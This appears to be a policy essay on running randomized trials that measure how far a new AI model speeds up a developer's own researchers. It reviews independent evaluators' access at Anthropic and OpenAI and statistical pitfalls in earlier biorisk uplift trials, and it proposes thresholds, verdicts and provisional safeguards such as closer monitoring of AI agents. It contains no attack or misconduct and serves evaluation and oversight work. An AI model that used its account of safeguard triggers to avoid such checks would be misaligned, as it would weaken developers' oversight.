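In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six people. The security specialist Jacob Krell objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. A trial with forty participants is a much narrower job than auditing a company.

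METR's 11-week investigation of research acceleration at Anthropic, which was separate from this programme, shows how much an outsider can learn without a trial. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. A trial couldn't test that percentage directly, but it would replace some of the guesswork about how much AI helps each researcher.

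ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions of METR's report by arguing that explaining the speedup could help others go faster. A speedup measured in a trial reveals much less than such an explanation about how the company achieved it. But the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Before a trial begins, an outside operator should therefore secure the right to publish its main numbers.

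OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The work ranges from a six-week pilot by Transluce to a four-month one by a six-person team from Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial work focuses on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards. None of the four organisations has been assigned to measure how much AI speeds up research.

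Critics argue that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff also must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

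Advance approval would matter less in a trial, because OpenAI could approve all the participants. The publication rules would be a bigger obstacle. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In an uplift trial, participants provide some of the most important information, such as which tasks they withheld and whether they broke the rules.

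### Six weeks with an outside operator

In the hypothetical trial, the forty researchers use the version of the new model that the rest of the research staff would get, with the same safeguards, permissions and agent software. Each task has a computing limit based on one researcher's share of capacity after a general launch. The developer freezes both models and their software before the first task.

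Preparation begins while the new model is still in training. The researchers list and forecast their tasks, and a few of them rehearse the procedure with the current model. AI agents can also act as trial participants to find confusing instructions, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested.

| Week | Activity |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | One day of training, then normal work with the new model and two half-days with the reference model |
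| 3–5 | Four tasks per researcher, about 24 hours of active work on average |
| 6 | Final reviews and analysis |

On the training day, colleagues who tested early versions show what the model does well and badly on the company's own code. Each researcher then has to use every main feature once and run three agents at once. After that, she can use the model as much or as little as she likes. Other staff get the same training when they receive the model.

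Nobody else on the research staff uses the new model during these six weeks. If people work 1.25x as fast with it as with their current model, the rest of the staff lose about a week and a half of work at their current pace. A company that finishes a model every month or two couldn't delay every model this long without keeping most of its staff a model behind, so it runs a full trial every six months and relies on automated tests in between. If scores on those tests jump as much as they did between the last two models it put through a trial, it starts the next trial early.

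Three months after each trial, the same forty researchers repeat it with new tasks to find out whether practice has increased the speedup. If the staff have moved to a newer model by then, the repeat uses that model, so the developer can't tell how much of any increase came from practice.

A nonprofit with no shares in the developer and no other business with it runs the trial, and donations or a pooled fund cover its costs. METR would be a plausible choice because it has already run similar trials. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models.

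The operator makes the random assignments, receives the activity logs directly and runs an analysis it registered before the first task. The developer provides the reviewers and computers, and may redact task content. It can't block publication of the speedup, its confidence interval, the number of people who refused to take part, the share of work they withheld or anonymous reports of rule-breaking. Because the volunteers are still the developer's employees, the operator also compares a random sample of their reported hours with the logs.

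## Deciding what a result shows

At the end of the six weeks, the outside operator will give the developer an estimated speedup and a confidence interval, and the developer will have to choose its safeguards based on these. In the debate about the biology trials, many readers mistook "no significant difference" for "no added risk".

### From "not significant" to "no risk"

RAND's conclusion has been stated in several ways, some stronger than others. Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans written with and without a model. RAND's abstract states that models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024) quotes a version that omits "measurably" and states that language models "do not increase the risk". He thought this might overstate the results, because the study tested only how well people wrote plans. He made the same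 objection to OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift", because OpenAI tested only access to information.

Other readers drew stronger conclusions. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although the post itself said the sample was too small to reveal small effects. A newsletter article, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, reported "negligible additional risk".

The researchers were more careful in the body of their reports. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being able to help plan an attack. OpenAI took its non-significant result as a sign that its research-only GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. Walsh added that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants.

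What a model can do also doesn't establish uplift. Brent and McKelvey warn that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security, and they document three models from 2024 giving accurate technical guidance in conversation. But they had no comparison group, so they can't show how much more people could achieve with the models than without them.

RAND could have drawn a firmer conclusion from its data if it had set a threshold in advance. The upper end of the confidence interval for the models' effect is a gain of 0.80 points, which would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3 on a scale where plans count as satisfactory only from 7. If RAND had decided beforehand to warn of a danger only if models raised the average plan to 7, its 12 teams would have been enough to rule out an effect that large for participants like these, though not a gain of half a point.

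### One question or fifty tests

OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two cohorts, which gave 50 comparisons between people with and without GPT-4. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 92% of the time. OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each difference must be significant at the 0.1% level. For groups of 25, this stricter threshold raises the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from about 0.7 standard deviations to more than 1.1.

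No difference was significant after the correction. But OpenAI says in a footnote to its accuracy results that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only "total accuracy" and so made no correction. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this means the experts, the students or both. It more likely means the experts, because their gain was more than three times the students'.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction, because it is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus is right about that question, but some of his other arguments show why corrections are needed. He highlights one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level OpenAI considered concerning,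 compared with one of 25 without it. He chose this task after seeing the results for all five, and even for a single task, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

Marcus also observes that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it could easily have done better on all five.

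The usual solution is to name one primary outcome before the trial, test it without a correction and treat everything else as exploratory. Marcus called for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, meaning one the researchers publicly commit to before collecting data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a single primary outcome. The forty-researcher trial already has one, which is the hours of active work until a reviewer accepts the result. Its secondary outcomes can help explain the trial's conclusion but can't change it.

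### Which mistake costs more

OpenAI had a broader objection to relying on statistical significance. Many statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, a false negative may be far worse, because it means the warning system has failed. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict 0.5% significance level, partly because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. A developer that used this level to test whether AI speeds up its researchers at all would miss more real speedups than with a looser threshold.

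Much of this conflict goes away if the developer has to show that the speedup is below a threshold, because a strict standard of evidence then makes missed dangers rarer. Statisticians call a test with this reversed burden of proof an equivalence or non-inferiority test, and the guidelines suggest considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect.

How strict the standard should be depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous speedup than to take unnecessary precautions. If it is ten times as bad, precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability of a dangerous speedup exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A more cautious rule is to require precautions unless the whole 95% interval is below the threshold. Without other information about the speedup, that rule requires precautions once the probability of a dangerous speedup reaches 2.5%, which makes sense if missing one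 is 39 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions. An 80% interval would imply a ratio of 9 to 1. The developer should choose the ratio before it sees the result.

### Three possible verdicts

Once the developer has fixed a threshold, it can compare the confidence interval with it:

- **Below:** the whole interval is under the threshold.
- **Above:** the whole interval is over the threshold.
- **Undecided:** the interval includes the threshold.

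Suppose the threshold is 2x and two trials both estimate a speedup of 1.5x. In the first, the standard error of the log speedup is 0.12, so the 95% interval runs from 1.5 × e^(−1.96 × 0.12) to 1.5 × e^(1.96 × 0.12), or about 1.2x to 1.9x. This rules out 2x, so the verdict is "below". In the second, the standard error is 0.20 and the interval is about 1.01x to 2.2x, which includes 2x, so the verdict is "undecided". A conventional significance test would not distinguish the two trials, because both intervals exclude 1x.

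The forty-researcher trial has a standard error of 0.17. Its verdict is "below" if the estimate is under about 1.4x and "above" if it is over about 2.8x. The table shows how often each verdict would occur.

| True speedup | Below | Undecided | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 1.2x | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 1.5x | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| 2x | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 3x | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| 4x | 0% | 2% | 98% |

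A trial that would almost certainly distinguish a 2x speedup from no speedup can still be poor at showing whether the true speedup is above or below 2x.

### After an undecided result

I think an undecided result should trigger the same safeguards as a result above the threshold until the developer has better evidence. Otherwise a developer could avoid safeguards by running a small trial. If the true speedup is 3x, a trial with forty researchers would give the verdict "above" about 66% of the time, but a trial with ten would do so only about 22% of the time. This rule also gives the developer a reason to make its trials precise.

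This policy would often apply the extra safeguards to models that don't need them. A model with a true speedup of 1.5x would get them in 61% of trials. The provisional safeguards should therefore be ones that are easy to lift, such as closer monitoring of AI agents and an outside review before the company trains its next model.

The developer can also collect more data. A second round with forty new researchers would reduce the standard error from 0.17 to 0.12, enough to change the verdict on an estimate of 1.5x from "undecided" to "below".

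A developer that keeps adding rounds until it gets the verdict it wants will eventually get it by luck. If the true speedup is exactly 2x, one round has a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that the speedup is below 2x, and checking again after a second round raises that chance to about 4%. Using 97% intervals for both checks brings the chance back to about 2.5%, but only if the developer fixes the number of rounds in advance.

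### What pooling assumes

A Bayesian analysis can combine individual results that are too sparse to support a conclusion on their own. Hong and colleagues pooled all five of Active Site's tasks, which raised the estimated success ratio for the three core tasks from 0.79 to 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). The estimate changed from an apparent loss to an apparent gain because it now also drew on the results for each task separately, where people with models had mostly done better.

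Pooling results this way assumes that the tasks are similar enough for success at one to be evidence about another. If models help people keep cells alive but mislead them about DNA, the problem won't show up in the average. Hong and colleagues tried several versions of the analysis and got similar overall estimates, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

An AI developer would face the same difficulty. Suppose its trial finds a speedup of 3x for engineering and 1.5x for experiments, and the natural logarithm of each has a standard error of 0.23. A pooled analysis moves both estimates towards their common average of 2.1x. How far it moves them depends on how much speedups usually differ between kinds of work. If their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimates become about 2.5x and 1.8x. If it is 0.5, they become 2.8x and 1.6x. The analyst can't tell which assumption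 is right from only two kinds of work, so the choice between them would largely determine how far the estimates move.

Pooling is more useful when a trial has many kinds of task, or when the developer has run several similar trials. The developer should preregister the assumptions behind the pooling and also report the unpooled result.

### Forecasts and blinded grading

Timestamped forecasts prevent people from persuading themselves after a trial that they expected the result, and show what people learned from the trial. Active Site's forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. The 27% forecast is clearly inconsistent with the trial's result, which is compatible with a true rate of at most about 13% with models. The ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the forecasters may have been right about how much models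 help in relative terms.

An AI developer could ask its safety staff, the trial's participants and some outside forecasters for the probability of each verdict. It should also ask the managers who will make the decision what they would do after each one. If they would release the model under the same safeguards whatever the result, the developer can skip the trial.

Because participants always know whether they are using the new model, the people grading their work should not know which model they used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying information, shuffling the work and measuring how well graders agree with each other. The operator can test the blinding by asking graders to guess which model each participant used. If they are right for 96 of the 160 tasks (60%), chance is an unlikely explanation and the blinding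 has partly failed.

Blinded graders can't correct for participants' enthusiasm. A researcher who is excited about the new model may concentrate harder when she uses it, and the recorded hours will include that effect.

### The most productive researchers

A few exceptional researchers may account for much of a company's progress, so the developer may care more about their speedup than about the average. The forty-researcher trial can estimate their speedup only roughly. If ten of the forty count as the most productive, the standard error for that group is 0.34, and an estimate of 2x has an interval from about 1.0x to 3.9x. The trial could reliably detect a difference between these ten and the other thirty only if one group's speedup were about three times the other's.

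Comparing significance levels between subgroups adds to the risk of error. In Active Site's trial, among people with only the internet, those with better nonverbal reasoning were significantly more likely to keep their cells alive (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020). Among people with models, the relationship was not significant (odds ratio 1.84, p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost the same, and Hong and colleagues found no evidence of a difference when they tested for one directly (p = 0.90), so these results don't show that models make reasoning ability less important.

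The developer should use the previous year's records to define which researchers count as its most productive, and register that definition before the trial. If it picked them by their performance during the trial, it would partly select people who happened to get easy tasks. If their speedup could affect the verdict, the developer should recruit more of them.

### Who controls the analysis

A developer may want a low estimate to avoid safeguards, or a high one to impress investors. Walsh expected a perceived conflict of interest to remain if AI companies fund their own studies, but noted that funding nonprofits or universities doesn't by itself give them access to unreleased models.

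Active Site's trial shows how to make a study verifiable by outsiders. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began, and a separate analysis plan before anyone saw which group was which. The trial's independent statistician drew the random assignments from a public source of random numbers at times specified in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it produced the groups they wanted. The funders had no authority over the design, but two of them each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. One of the two was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

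Registering a plan still leaves analysts some choices. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, when independent analysts reexamined studies in the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. Such a difference in estimates could change the verdict when a result is near a threshold. A second analyst should therefore analyze the AI R&D trial's data without seeing the operator's result.

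### Two standards for reporting

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities. It mainly covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but they expect it would be fairly easy to extend to AI self-improvement. The main checklist excludes human trials, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on them, so the 2026 trial guidelines are only partly right to describe STREAM as excluding them.

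| | STREAM | 2026 trial guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Benchmarks, with preliminary advice on human trials | Randomized trials with people |
| Purpose | Clear reporting | Good design, analysis and reporting |
| Interpretation | State which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out | Fix a practical threshold in advance; use p < 0.005 for novel claims |
| Preregistration | State what would falsify the conclusions and whether this was preregistered | Register the protocol and publish the analysis plan |
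| Sensitive details | Let an independent third party see them and publish a statement | Share data, code and materials in public repositories |
| Conflicts | Report notable disagreements about the results | Disclose funding, interests and who made the decisions |

The guidelines are more useful for designing the AI R&D trial, because STREAM was designed not to assess the quality of the underlying test. But an AI company is unlikely to put its researchers' code in a public repository, so STREAM's third-party statement is a more practical way to handle trade secrets. Under STREAM, developers also report how long they had to interpret their results before deployment, which would show whether a trial finished too late to affect the deployment decision.

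*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its 33 guidelines improves research. Neither those guidelines nor the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues requires a developer to state what it will do if the result is inconclusive.

### The rule for the forty researchers

The hypothetical developer sets its threshold at a total speedup of 2x over working without AI. To get the total, the operator multiplies the trial's result by the reference model's own speedup from the separate experiment. Before the first task, the operator registers this rule:

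1. There will be at most two rounds, the second with forty other researchers. Both use 97% intervals for the total speedup.
2. The verdict is "below" if the upper limit is under 2x even after the operator divides it by 1 − w, where w is the share of work that researchers withheld. The normal safeguards then apply.
3. The verdict is "above" if the lower limit is over 2x. The stricter safeguards then apply.
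4. Any other result is "undecided". The stricter safeguards apply provisionally, and the second round begins.
5. If the combined result is still undecided, the stricter safeguards stay until the next regular trial.

Suppose the first round finds that researchers work 2x as fast with the new model as with the reference model, with a 95% interval from 1.4x to 2.8x. The separate experiment found that researchers work 1.2x as fast with the reference model as without AI, with a standard error of 0.10. The total speedup is then 2.4x, with a 97% interval from about 1.6x to 3.7x. That interval includes 2x, so the verdict is "undecided". If the second round produces the same estimate, the interval narrows to between 1.7x and 3.4x, which still includes 2x, so the developer keeps the stricter safeguards.
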